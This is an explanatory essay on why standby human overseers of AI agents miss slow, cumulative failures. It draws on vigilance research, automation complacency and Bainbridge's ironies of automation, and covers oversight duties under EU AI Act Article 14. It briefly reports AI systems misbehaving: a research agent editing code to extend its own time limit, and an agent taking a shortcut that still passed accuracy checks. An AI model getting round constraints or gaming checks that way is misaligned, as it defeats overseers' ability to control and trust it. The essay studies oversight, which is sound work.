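# Why standby human overseers miss slow, cumulative failures

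## What is a standby overseer, and what makes a failure slow?

Human oversight of an automated system means that people monitor the system and step in when it goes wrong. Aviation, nuclear power and industrial production have depended on it for decades, and regulators and companies now prescribe it for artificial intelligence as well. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe oversight as a deliberate activity, which means an organisation has to assign someone to it and train them. They judge its effectiveness by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. This standard is demanding because a person can watch a screen for months without doing either.

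AI agents make the overseer's job harder. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools, such as a web browser or a payment system, to carry out a task over many steps without a person directing each one. People who give an agent a task also let it choose how to do it. Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a study for the research institute Data & Society, call this delegating discretion as well as action. An overseer therefore has to judge how the agent did the task as well as the result.

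### Approving, watching and being on call

People oversee agents in three main ways, which differ in what the person gets to see.

An approver checks each action before the agent takes it. The agent shows the command it is about to run or the payment it is about to make, then waits for approval. The approver sees that action clearly but usually sees little of what came before it.

A watcher lets the agent work and follows its actions on a log or a dashboard. In principle the watcher can see everything, including the order of events and any trend in them, but there is far too much to read. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer a single trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents.

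A person on call does other work and looks only when prompted by an alarm, a complaint, a request from the agent, or a rule that sends certain cases to a human. They see only what these prompts bring to their attention.

A standby overseer is someone whose job is to step in when the system goes wrong, but who doesn't do the work or approve each step. The term covers people who watch the system and people on call. It excludes approvers, because the agent cannot proceed until they answer.

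Other writers classify oversight differently. Practitioners often speak of people "in", "on" or "over" the loop, and they mix these arrangements within one system. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes designs in which people monitor actions in general and review individual ones only if they exceed a set value or involve a vulnerable group. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, grade agents by the role left to the user. Their "approver" hears from the agent only when it gets stuck or needs approval for something consequential, so despite the name this user is mostly on call. Their "observer", at the highest level of autonomy, has activity logs and an emergency off-switch. They call a helper who assists an agent during a test, when the agent asks, a "standby user". A standby overseer has a harder job, because the agent may be going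 wrong without asking for help.

Standby roles are becoming more common as overseers stop approving every action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of the coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts, which the company takes as a sign that many click through by reflex. But they reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, so they do read some of what it shows them. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* summarises an earlier Anthropic study that found a similar drift. Experienced users move towards automatic approval but interrupt more often when something seems unusual, which is a sensible way to supervise as long as failures seem unusual.

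### Failures that never trip the rule

In a slow, cumulative failure, each step is small and looks tolerable, but the total keeps growing until it is harmful, and no single event meets the overseer's rule for acting.

Suppose a shop lets an AI agent pay refunds on its own but has it refer any refund above a fixed limit to a member of staff for review. Each day the agent overpays customers by slightly more than the day before, but no refund reaches the limit, so the staff member has nothing to review while the shop's losses grow.

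The shop's procedure hasn't broken down, but its rule measures the size of each payment, and the harm lies in the sum. Other failures happen all at once. In 2024, Sakana AI tested a system for automating research, and when experiments ran past their time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit. Passi and Singh use the case to show an agent getting around a constraint, but it is also an event that a person can write a rule against in advance, and that rule would catch it the first time.

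*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) opens with a mild real example. Anthropic had its model Claude run a small vending machine in an office for a month. Claude repeatedly sold novelty metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them, and by the end of the month the machine had lost money. Parts of the episode were hard to overlook, such as Claude's proposal to deliver products in person wearing a blue blazer, but the loss-making sales looked like ordinary sales.

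The total can grow in two ways. In the refunds case, the errors add up, but none causes another. In a long task, an early mistake can also cause errors in later steps, as when an agent misreads a file, builds a table on the misreading, and then draws conclusions from the table. Feng and colleagues warn of this compounding in agents that run without user intervention.

Onset is the moment the system begins to depart from acceptable behaviour, here the day of the first overpayment. In real cases, people can identify it only afterwards, by reconstructing what happened. The baseline is the record of normal behaviour, such as refunds in ordinary weeks, that someone compares with current behaviour. Detection delay is the time from onset until someone or something recognises the failure. Harm at intervention is the total damage done before someone stops or corrects the system. A short detection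 delay does not guarantee low harm, since a manager who recognises the overpayments on Monday may not switch the agent off until Friday.

An intervention threshold is the stated level of a measured quantity at which the overseer must act. The shop's threshold applies to each single payment, but it could instead apply to the accumulated departure from the baseline. A standard statistical tool for this is the cumulative sum chart, which adds up small departures and signals when their total passes a limit.

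It also matters who sees the evidence. Gaube and colleagues separate real-time oversight, in which someone corrects or halts single outputs, from systemic oversight, in which someone examines the system's aggregate behaviour over days or weeks. They note that some signals drift over time or emerge only in the aggregate. An organisation can easily make one person responsible for stepping in but show them only single outputs, while the weekly figures go to someone without that responsibility.

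### Misses, false alarms and the carton of milk

Psychologists use signal detection theory to describe the task of spotting trouble. For example, someone might sniff a carton of milk to decide whether to pour it away. Drinking milk that has gone bad is a miss, because the person failed to report a real failure, while pouring away good milk is a false alarm, because they reported a failure when nothing was wrong.

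How often each error happens depends on the person's sensitivity and their response criterion. Sensitivity is how well they can tell sour milk from fresh, regardless of how ready they are to throw it out. A heavy cold lowers it. The response criterion is how much evidence they need before acting. Someone who hates waste waits for an unmistakable smell, while someone whom sour milk made ill last month pours it away at the first doubt. Changing the criterion makes one error less common but the other more common. To reduce both, the person needs a better sense of smell or better evidence, such as the date on the carton.

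Researchers calculate both quantities from two rates: the hit rate, which is the share of real failures the person reports, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of sound cases the person wrongly reports. They convert each rate into a z-score, its position on a bell curve in standard deviations from the middle. Then

sensitivity: d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

criterion: c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

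A person who rejects 84% of sour cartons and 16% of good ones has a d′ of about 2 and a c of about 0. A more suspicious person who rejects 93% of sour cartons and 31% of good ones also has a d′ of about 2, but a c of about −0.5. The second person catches more sour milk but also rejects more good milk, and is no better at telling the two apart.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies this distinction to language models that oversee another system by accepting or rejecting its recommendations. One of its hypotheses is that a longer record of the system's working makes the overseer more likely to reject recommendations, including correct ones, without necessarily changing how well it tells good ones from bad. If something similar holds for people, giving human overseers more to read could make them reject more often without changing their sensitivity.

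Judging milk is simpler than overseeing a refunds agent in one respect, because each carton gets a single verdict that is either right or wrong. A standby overseer monitors a continuous process, so even a failure reported in the sixth week technically counts as a hit. For slow failures, the number of misses is therefore not enough to judge an overseer without the detection delay.

### The four stages of an intervention

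To stop a failure, the overseer has to notice that something has changed, interpret the change as a failure, decide to step in, and act in time. Gaube and colleagues divide the work in nearly the same way, into monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening. Each stage depends on the one before, so the overseer won't stop the failure if any stage goes wrong. If each stage succeeds nine times in ten, given that the previous one has succeeded, the overseer stops the failure only about two times in three.

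An overseer can miss a failure because the evidence never reaches them or because their attention is elsewhere. The second problem includes the vigilance decrement, in which people become worse at detecting rare signals the longer they keep watch, and automation complacency, in which they check an automated system less than its risk warrants because it has usually worked.

Interpretation can fail even when someone looks directly at the result. In the biology laboratory that Passi and Singh studied, researchers asked an agent to compare the movement of fruit flies with a light on and off. The agent should have averaged the speeds for each fly and then across the group. Instead, it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the final numbers fell within the permitted tolerance and the run counted as correct. The team found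 the shortcut only when they went back through the agent's steps.

The decision to stop depends partly on the overseer's position and nerve. Gaube and colleagues list authority, willingness and a sense of responsibility among the things an overseer needs, and the cost of a stoppage among the things that discourage intervention. A slow failure makes the decision harder because each day's figures are hardly worse than the previous day's, so no day stands out as the one on which to stop.

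An overseer can act in time only if the control works and someone can still limit the damage. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that rolling an agent back requires a safe earlier state to return to, and that an agent whose actions are irreversible may leave none. Event-triggered emergency shutdowns have a different weakness, because someone must specify the events in advance.

Product design tends to favour the last stage. Passi and Singh found that the builders of the agents they observed focused on ways for users to intervene, and sometimes on control, and neglected what users know and can observe. A confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what an agent has done, but users who can't tell when to intervene get little use from a pause button.

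### What the law promises

Companies promise in their product announcements that humans can intervene. When OpenAI introduced its agent mode in 2025, it told users they were always in control because ChatGPT would ask before taking consequential actions and they could interrupt it at any point. In the European Union, Article 14 of the AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure.

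*Article 14*, in the consolidated text on the European Commission's page, requires providers, the companies that put such systems on the market, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor it for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to halt the system in a safe state, with a "stop" button or something similar, and to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much. The awareness requirement is modest, since a person can know about the bias and still show it.

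As of December 2026, these duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. The Annex III date had been 2 August 2026, as the National Law Review notes. Systems on the market before the new dates generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

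Many agents will stay outside Article 14 even then. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that most AI agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk, and a shop's refunds agent probably would not be high-risk. They also find that the Act's duties are uneven. Providers must design for oversight and specify oversight measures. Deployers, the organisations that use the system, must assign competent people and monitor the system, but they have no clear duty to implement all the measures the provider specifies.

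Article 14 sets no time limit for detecting a failure and no threshold for intervening. The only number in it is the minimum of two people who must verify a match from certain biometric identification systems before anyone acts on it. One figure could hardly suit both exam marking and a power grid, but Article 14 also does not require providers or deployers to choose a figure for their own system.

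Article 14 also does not require anyone to test the overseers, so a provider could meet every item on its list without doing so. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) makes the broader complaint that governance frameworks list what overseers must be able to do but contain little about whether people can realistically do it. One direct way to find out is a planted failure, a fault introduced on purpose, without the overseer's knowledge, to see whether and when the overseer catches it.

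## How well do people keep watch when little happens?

A standby overseer has to notice a change before acting on it. Psychologists have studied this kind of watching since the Second World War, when radar operators in British aircraft searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. The operators were well trained and wanted to succeed, but the longer they watched, the more signals they missed. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter written with tank crews in mind, recounts how the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

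### Mackworth's clock

Mackworth's test, described in his 1948 paper, reproduced the monotony of a radar watch and little else. A person sat alone facing a plain white surface, on which a six-inch pointer moved in a circle like the hand of a clock, one jump every second. Occasionally the pointer jumped twice the usual distance, and the person had to report this signal. *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking* (Shalev, 2022) gives the rate as 12 signals in 20 minutes, while Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock* gives about 12 per half-hour. They may both be right, since some gaps between signals were much longer than others. At these rates, only about one jump in 100 or 150 was a signal.

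The longest watch lasted two hours. Donald Broadbent reports in *Perception and Communication* (1958) that people did considerably better in the first half-hour than in any later one. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that accuracy fell by about 10% after the first 30 minutes, then declined more gradually over the remaining 90. This decline is called the vigilance decrement. Mackworth also found it with a simulated radar screen and a listening test, and the RAF found a similar early drop in its records of real submarine detections.

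Some changes to the routine prevented the decline. When two people alternated half-hour shifts, each came back fully efficient. A loudspeaker that announced after every signal whether the person had caught it kept performance up for the whole two hours. A telephone call after an hour, asking the person to do even better, restored full efficiency, but Broadbent notes that the effect wore off after another half-hour. In another version, Mackworth told people to be especially alert while an aircraft on a second display crossed a danger zone. This made no difference, which suggests that organisations shouldn't rely mainly on telling people to stay alert.

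Later experiments gave uneven results. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, plotted the results of 37 studies on common graphs and estimated that detection fell by 10 percentage points on average, with half of the loss in the first 15 minutes. Many studies found much larger losses, and about as many found smaller ones. Teichner also had to estimate how well people detected the signals when fresh, because few experimenters had measured it properly. That starting level matters a great deal. If someone catches 75% of signals when fresh and 65% when tired, they miss 35 in every hundred when tired, but they would have missed 25 even at the start of the watch.

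### Pace, strength and memory

The pace of events strongly affects how well people keep watch. An event is anything the watcher has to inspect, such as a single jump of the pointer, whether or not it is a signal. When events come quickly, people detect fewer signals and their performance usually declines more over time. A faster stream can also make signals a smaller share of events, but *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites experimenters who held that share constant and still found the effect.

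Weak or brief signals also make the decline worse. In Mackworth's radar test, performance declined sharply for people watching for a dim echo but only a little for those watching for a bright one. Baker used a clock hand that swept round continuously and sometimes paused. In Teichner's plot of the results, people kept up fairly well when the pauses lasted 0.6 or 0.8 seconds, but their performance declined far more when the pauses were shorter.

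The third influence is whether the watcher has to remember what normal looks like. Raja Parasuraman tested this in 1979 with sounds that came either 15 or 30 times a minute. Some people listened for a tone hidden in a burst of noise, so each burst contained everything they needed. Others listened for a tone slightly louder than usual, so they had to remember the usual loudness. All the groups reported fewer signals as time passed. But Klein and Feltmate (2025) report in *The vigilance decrement*, a review of 75 years of this research, that sensitivity fell only among people who had to remember the usual loudness at the faster pace.

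A meta-analysis by See and colleagues (1995) then found that sensitivity fell in all but a small minority of 138 experimental conditions, drawn from 42 studies published between 1980 and 1992. For each condition, they divided the difference in sensitivity between the first and last periods of the watch by the scatter in the scores. The average fall was 0.73 and the median 0.55.

The effect of pace depended on the task. When people compared a sight or sound with a remembered standard, the predicted fall in sensitivity grew from almost nothing at the slowest pace to about 1.0 at the fastest. When they compared letters or digits with one, the predicted fall was slightly smaller at faster paces. Reading an AI agent's log with only a memory of what is normal is closer to comparing letters or digits, so slowing the log down might not improve the reader's sensitivity much.

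### Duller senses or stricter standards?

A person who reports fewer signals may have become less sensitive or may have adopted a stricter criterion for responding. Researchers have disagreed about this since 1963, when Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found a stricter criterion, while Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor found a loss of sensitivity. In 1977 John Swets, one of the developers of signal detection theory, reviewed the experiments and concluded that the criterion consistently became stricter and that sensitivity often did not change. See and colleagues' meta-analysis shifted the evidence toward a loss of sensitivity.

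A stricter criterion can be a reasonable response to experience. Experimenters usually let people practise with frequent signals and then give them a watch with few. As people learn how rare the signals are, they become more reluctant to report a doubtful one. In 1978, Craig reanalysed 30 studies and found that people typically began by reporting more signals than there were, then cut back until they reported about as many as there were.

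Thomson, Besner and Smilek argued in 2016 that much of the apparent loss of sensitivity was really this change of criterion. A stricter criterion should reduce both hits and false alarms. But in most modern vigilance tasks people make almost no false alarms from the start, so only hits can fall noticeably. A fall in hits alone looks like a loss of sensitivity.

The calculated d′ can fall even when a person's sensitivity has not changed. Suppose someone reports 95% of signals and 1% of ordinary events, which gives a d′ of about 4.0. Later the same person becomes stricter and reports 84% of signals and 0.13% of ordinary events. The true d′ is still about 4.0. But if each period contains only 100 ordinary events, the experimenter will probably record one false alarm in the first period and none in the second. A rate of zero has no usable z-score, so the experimenter might count the zero as half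 a false alarm, or 0.5%, which gives a calculated d′ of about 3.6.

Thomson and colleagues tested the argument by making false alarms more likely. People watched a stream of words and responded to any four-legged animal. The other words all named everyday objects for one group, but for the second group some named animals without four legs, which are easier to mistake for a target. When the researchers analysed every response, sensitivity seemed to fall in both groups. When they analysed only responses to animal words, sensitivity held steady, though the criterion still became stricter.

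Fraulini, Hancock and colleagues (2017) replied in *A Critical Examination of the Research and Theoretical Underpinnings* that Thomson and colleagues had misinterpreted earlier research and relied on a novel, nontraditional task. Klein and Feltmate agree that Thomson and colleagues passed over large parts of the literature. Their experimental result has held up better than their account of earlier research. Two of the critics, Hancock and Szalma, helped repeat the word task with 130 people in a laboratory. *Can vigilance tasks be administered online* reports that they found the same pattern when they used measures of sensitivity suited to the data.

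A third possibility is that people don't pay attention for part of the watch. McCarley and Yamani (2021) separated the three possibilities by varying the strength of the signal and plotting how often people reported it at each strength. A stricter criterion shifts the whole curve towards stronger signals, a loss of sensitivity makes it less steep, and lapses of attention lower its top end, because an inattentive person will miss even an obvious signal. McCarley and Yamani found evidence for all three.

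More recent results mostly suggest that performance declines because people adopt a stricter criterion for reporting a signal and lapse more often, rather than because they lose sensitivity. *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* describes an experiment in which 356 people made 40 judgements a minute, a pace meant to provoke a loss of sensitivity. Their criterion became stricter and they lapsed more often, but the analysis gave decisive evidence against a loss of sensitivity. A reanalysis of an earlier study traced the apparent loss of sensitivity in that study to a badly specified statistical model. Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*, also found that the criterion became stricter while sensitivity stayed the same.

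Klein and Feltmate still think a loss of sensitivity is possible in some tasks, and want the comparison across tasks redone with measures that avoid the false-alarm problem. That seems fair, but an organisation should not assume that its overseers miss things because they can no longer see them. Some overseers may see a doubtful case and let it pass, and better displays alone would not make them speak up.

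### Tired, bored or thinking of something else

Psychologists once thought that this decline occurred because vigilance tasks were too easy, leaving people bored and under-aroused. As evidence against this, Grier and colleagues (2003) point out that people who do these tasks rate them as mentally demanding. Resource theorists conclude that keeping watch uses up a limited supply of attention. The ratings are also consistent with boredom, though, because forcing oneself to attend to something boring is hard work.

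A rival account holds that people have as much attention as before but let it drift to other things. In Broadbent's 1958 version, people favour sources of information they have not attended to recently, so after a while they briefly notice a noise, an uncomfortable chair or a daydream, and miss any signal that arrives at that moment. Later versions emphasise competing goals, or a failure to keep the task's goal in mind.

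Several of the old experiments bear on these accounts. Mackworth found that a telephone call restored people's attention, which should not happen if attention were simply used up. A defender of the resource theory could answer that the recovery was only temporary, as if people had drawn on a reserve. Whittenburg, Ross and Andrews had people press one key for every ordinary jump of the clock and another for every double jump. Performance still declined, although the extra activity should have helped if inactivity were the cause. Mackworth and another researcher, Bakan, found a fresh decline when people came back a few days later. If people had only been learning how rare the signals were, they should have started the second session with the right expectation.

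Researchers could test these explanations more cleanly by varying the demands of the task, the rewards for attention and the frequency of signals separately, and by asking people at random moments what they were thinking about. The resource theory predicts that harder tasks produce a steeper decline and that only rest brings a lasting recovery. If competing goals are the cause, a good enough reward should hold people's attention without any rest, and misses should cluster when their minds wander. Klein and Feltmate expect that no single theory will explain the decline, since several of these processes can operate at once.

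### Rare things are easier to miss

Rarity causes people to miss things even when they haven't been watching for long. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner reported in 2005 that people searching images miss a much larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that researchers have since found the effect in trained radiologists and airport security officers, and that drivers are less likely to notice road hazards when hazards are rare. Targets are very rare in some real searches, such as North American breast screening, where about three or four women in every thousand have cancer.

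The size of the effect is clearest in a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that players found 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Their success depended on how often each particular item appeared, even though they were finding other illegal items all along. An overseer who regularly catches an agent's formatting errors may likewise be poorly prepared for a kind of failure that has never happened.

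Part of the explanation is again a stricter criterion. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, notes that rarity typically reduces both hits and false alarms, and that people also give up the search sooner. In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007), many of the misses were hasty responses that people could correct when given the chance. But the effect has persisted despite many other remedies, which is one reason airports plant images of threats among the real bags.

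### When the signal stays in view

Almost all the vigilance experiments used signals that disappeared within seconds, so a person who looked away at the wrong moment could not go back and check. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* contrasts this with medical screening, where the image stays in view until the expert moves on. The evidence of a slow failure usually stays available too. In the shop whose agent overpays refunds, for example, last week's payments are still in the records this week.

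Longer-lasting signals may remove much of the classic decline in performance over a watch. Fraser showed people a series of circles and asked them to report any of unusual size. Performance fell over the watch when each circle was visible for one second, but not when it was visible for more than two. Broadbent had people watch twenty dials and act when any of them showed a dangerous reading, which stayed until they acted. They responded as quickly at the end of the watch as at the beginning. Adams found no clear effect of signal duration on the decline, but Broadbent reports that people watching for long-lasting signals generally kept up their performance.

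A dial with a dangerous reading still provides clearer cues than a slow failure, because the person watching knows which readings are dangerous and one of them appears at a definite moment. The refunds drift upwards over weeks, and no mark shows where normal ends. Vigilance experiments last minutes or hours and include nothing like this drift. They also seat people in front of the display with little else to do, whereas someone on call may not be looking at all, and someone assigned to watch may check less as the system proves reliable.

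In an old experiment that comes a little closer to being on call, Elliott let people read or write while they listened for faint sounds. Reading and writing did not affect their performance, and it did not decline over the session, presumably because a sound reaches people whatever they are doing. But to be heard, the sounds had to be far louder than those similar listeners could detect when expecting one.

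## Why do people check a reliable system less?

Unlike the people in most vigilance experiments, a standby overseer usually has other work and decides how often to look at the automated system. After the system has worked well for months, the overseer tends to look less often. This drop in checking is automation complacency if the overseer checks less than the system's risk warrants.

The term "complacency" comes from aviation. A 1976 manual for classifying pilots' incident reports, quoted in *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction* (Prinzel, 2002), defined it as self-satisfaction that may leave a person less vigilant because they assume, without good reason, that all is well. Investigators used the term so often that in 1981 Earl Wiener, who studied cockpit automation, called for research on it.

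An early experiment found little evidence of complacency. In 1989, Thackray and Touchstone gave people a simulated air traffic control task and gave some of them an automated aid that advised on avoiding collisions. The aid failed twice in two hours. People were slow to react to the first failure but faster to react to the second, although growing complacency should have made them slower.

### The engine gauges

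Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) thought that this task gave people too little reason to neglect the automation, because they had only one thing to do, while pilots have several. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, they therefore had 40 people do three jobs at once in a flight simulation, over four 30-minute sessions. Participants kept a target centred with a joystick, moved fuel between tanks, and supervised a computer that managed the engine gauges.

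*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes the procedure in more detail for a version with 24 people. Sixteen times every ten minutes, the pointer on one of four gauges moved away from its normal position. Usually the computer caught the fault, turned on a red warning light and corrected the gauge within four seconds. When the computer missed a fault, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key before the gauge reset itself.

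For some people, the computer's reliability never changed. It caught either 87.5% of the faults, leaving the person two to catch every ten minutes, or 56.25%, leaving seven. For the others, it alternated between these two levels every ten minutes.

People working with a computer whose reliability alternated between high and low caught about 82% of the faults it missed. Those working with a computer of constant reliability caught only about 33%, with no significant difference between high and low reliability. The gap was clear after about 20 minutes. In the 24-person version of the experiment, the experimenters switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, so people had to catch every fault themselves. Those used to constant reliability then improved, but they still caught fewer faults than the others.

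The deficit disappeared when people had only the gauges to watch, and they detected the computer's misses very efficiently whether its reliability was constant or alternating. So the faults were easy enough to see, and people overlooked them because they were busy with something else.

Rarity cannot explain the result either, although it makes people miss things in other tasks. The less reliable constant computer left seven faults for people to catch in every ten minutes, and the alternating one left four and a half on average, yet people caught a much larger share with the alternating computer. The researchers had predicted this from the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of "premature cognitive commitment", which holds that people form a view of something when they first meet it and never reconsider if it keeps behaving the same way. When a computer's performance keeps changing, people have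 a reason to reconsider.

The best-known experiment on complacency, from 1992, showed that people neglect a consistent system, even if it misses nearly half of all faults. It did not show that reliability itself causes neglect. Bagheri and Jamieson got a different result when they repeated the experiment. In their repeat, discussed in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* (2004), people with the constant, highly reliable computer did worse than every other group. Both experiments spread 24 people over four schedules, and with groups that small, a real difference can easily be missed or a false one can appear. An overseer of a good system usually faces both reliability and consistency, and it remains unclear how much each contributes to the effect.

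People may also have neglected the computer partly because they were following instructions. In the 1992 version, the experimenters told them to focus on the joystick and the fuel, then added that the computer was not completely reliable and that they had to supervise it. Organisations give standby overseers much the same instructions when they assign them other work and ask them to monitor the system as well.

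Two later experiments addressed other doubts. In 1997, Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman moved the gauges to the centre of the screen, in case people had missed the faults only because the gauges were off to one side. People still monitored the computer poorly when its reliability stayed constant. Real systems seldom fail every few minutes, so in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), Molloy and Parasuraman had the automation fail only once. More people caught the failure when it came early in the session than when it came late. A single failure is closer to what an overseer faces, although the whole session still lasted less than an hour.

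### Attention goes to the other work

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the research and explained complacency by how people divide their attention. When manual tasks compete with an automated one for attention, people favor the manual tasks, because these suffer at once if neglected, while the automated task usually goes well whether or not anyone is watching.

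"Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation" (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) concludes that both experts and novices become complacent, and that simple practice does not cure it. It also concludes that automation bias, or relying too much on a system's output, affects experts and teams too, and that training and instructions do not prevent it. Reminding everyone to be careful after a missed failure will therefore probably not help.

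Practice may not make people better overseers, because the system works during most of it. Prinzel summarises several studies in which people's trust in a machine fell after it malfunctioned, then recovered as long as nothing else went wrong. Each uneventful day gives overseers a little more reason to look elsewhere, and they get no feedback about what they would have missed.

People do not always rely on an automated system less after seeing it fail. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019), a review for the research organisation MITRE, describes experiments by Victor Riley in which people could hand a simple sorting task to an automated aid. Students did not use the aid less after it failed. In a follow-up with pilots, a third kept using it the whole time it was failing.

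People also differ in how prone they are to complacency, but the difference may not have much to do with automation. Gawron describes a study in which 40 students filled in a questionnaire about their attitudes to automated devices, then did the gauge, joystick and fuel tasks. Those who scored high for complacency did worse with both the automated gauges and the joystick. If they had only shifted attention from the gauges to the manual work, they should have done better with the joystick. Questionnaire scores also correlated strongly, at 0.71, with a measure of everyday lapses such as failing to notice road signs. The questionnaire may partly pick out people who are inattentive in general.

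### Bainbridge's ironies

An overseer who checks less also learns less about the system. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation takes away the experience a person needs to supervise it. She was writing mainly about industrial plants, where designers automated what they could and left the operator to monitor the result and take over in an emergency.

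Taking over requires skill and knowledge of how the process behaves and what state it is in, all of which people acquire by running it. An experienced operator can bring a plant to a new setting smoothly with a few actions, while a novice overshoots and has to correct repeatedly. But someone who has only monitored for a long time may have become a novice again. When the readings swing, they can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or they have handled it clumsily.

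Knowledge fades in a similar way, because people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on monitors who had once run the process by hand, and that later generations would not have their skills. Monitors also need an up-to-date picture of the process. Operators of manual plants sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A monitor who has just been called in by an alarm has not had that preparation.

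The better the automation works, the less often people have to intervene, and the less practice they get. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training people. That spending is hard to justify, since those people will appear to do almost nothing.

A company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better or faster than a person, yet it asks a person to check those decisions. The person can't follow every decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results seem acceptable. Keeping a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge also thought it unwise to make the computer fail more often to keep people alert, because they would stop trusting it.

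Bainbridge overstated the limits of human attention when she wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch on an uneventful display for more than about half an hour. She cited Mackworth's experiments, but his watchers still caught many of the signals after half an hour. The rest of her argument does not depend on this claim and has held up well. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a review of three fields that rely heavily on technology, found that systems had become faster and more reliable but that the ironies she described remained.

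Slow failures make some of these problems easier and others harder. If a shop's AI agent has been overpaying refunds for three weeks, a manager who discovers this can usually take half an hour to study the records before acting, which a pilot taking over a falling aircraft cannot do. But the manager has to notice the overpayments first, and Bainbridge describes how automation can hide this kind of trend.

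If a tank has a slowly growing leak, a controller that keeps the water level constant will open the inlet valve further as the leak grows. The level stays normal until the valve is fully open, and by the time the level starts to fall, the leak is large. Bainbridge calls this camouflage and recommends that automatic systems also monitor unusual movements in the process. Someone watching the valve would see trouble long before someone watching the level. Similarly, an agent told to keep complaints low might pay larger and larger refunds, and a manager who looked only at complaints would see no problem.

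### How often should someone look?

In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to treating a missed failure as evidence that people checked too little, as this section has done so far. When a person has several jobs, every look at one takes time from the others. If a system rarely fails, the best plan may be to look at it rarely, and someone who follows this plan perfectly will still miss some failures. A miss therefore doesn't prove complacency. To prove it, a researcher has to work out how often the person should have looked and show that they looked less often.

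The objection is also about blame. Aerossurance's *Complacency* quotes Moray and Inagaki's remark that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design". An investigator who attributes an accident to complacency blames someone but may explain very little. The same article describes a 2015 near miss on a railway near Doncaster, which the track workers put down to complacency. They had already walked back along the line once that day, with trains running, without harm, so they did it again after lunch. They may have misjudged the danger, or they may have understood and accepted it. "Complacency" can describe either case, although the two call for different remedies.

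Bagheri and Jamieson took up the challenge and calculated an ideal pattern of looking for the gauge, joystick and fuel tasks. They assumed that a person can make at most one look per second. For each task they estimated a cost, C, which runs from 1 if the person never looks to 0 if they look all the time. For the gauges, the cost is the share of faults missed. If x, y and z are the numbers of looks per second at the gauges, the joystick display and the fuel display, the ideal pattern is the one that

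minimises C₁(x) + C₂(y) + C₃(z), where x + y + z ≤ 1.

The answer was to look at the gauges about every 4.3 seconds, the joystick display every 1.5 seconds and the fuel every 8.5 seconds. The figures were almost identical for the more reliable computer and the less reliable one. This seems to contradict Moray and Inagaki, because it implies that people should check a reliable system about as often as an unreliable one.

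But this result depends on scoring misses as a share of all faults. A fault stayed visible for ten seconds however rare it was, so catching a given share of the faults took the same number of looks in both cases. Under this scoring, missing two faults out of two was also as bad as missing seven out of seven. If each missed fault counted as a fixed loss instead, checking the reliable computer would bring less benefit, and the ideal checking rate would fall. Moray and Inagaki's argument holds wherever people care about the total damage, as most organisations do.

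The researchers also tracked people's eyes. Those with the constant, highly reliable computer looked at the gauges less than the other groups did and less than the model recommended, which seems to show complacency. But they looked more after the first half-hour, and by the eighth ten-minute block they looked about as much as everyone else. Bagheri and Jamieson take this as evidence against complacency, which should have grown as people got used to the computer. Yet these people continued to detect fewer faults. Some may have looked at the gauges without taking in the readings, much as Bainbridge's operators might write down numbers without taking them in. If so, an organisation can't tell whether its overseers are paying attention by counting how often they open a dashboard.

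### When late checks cost more

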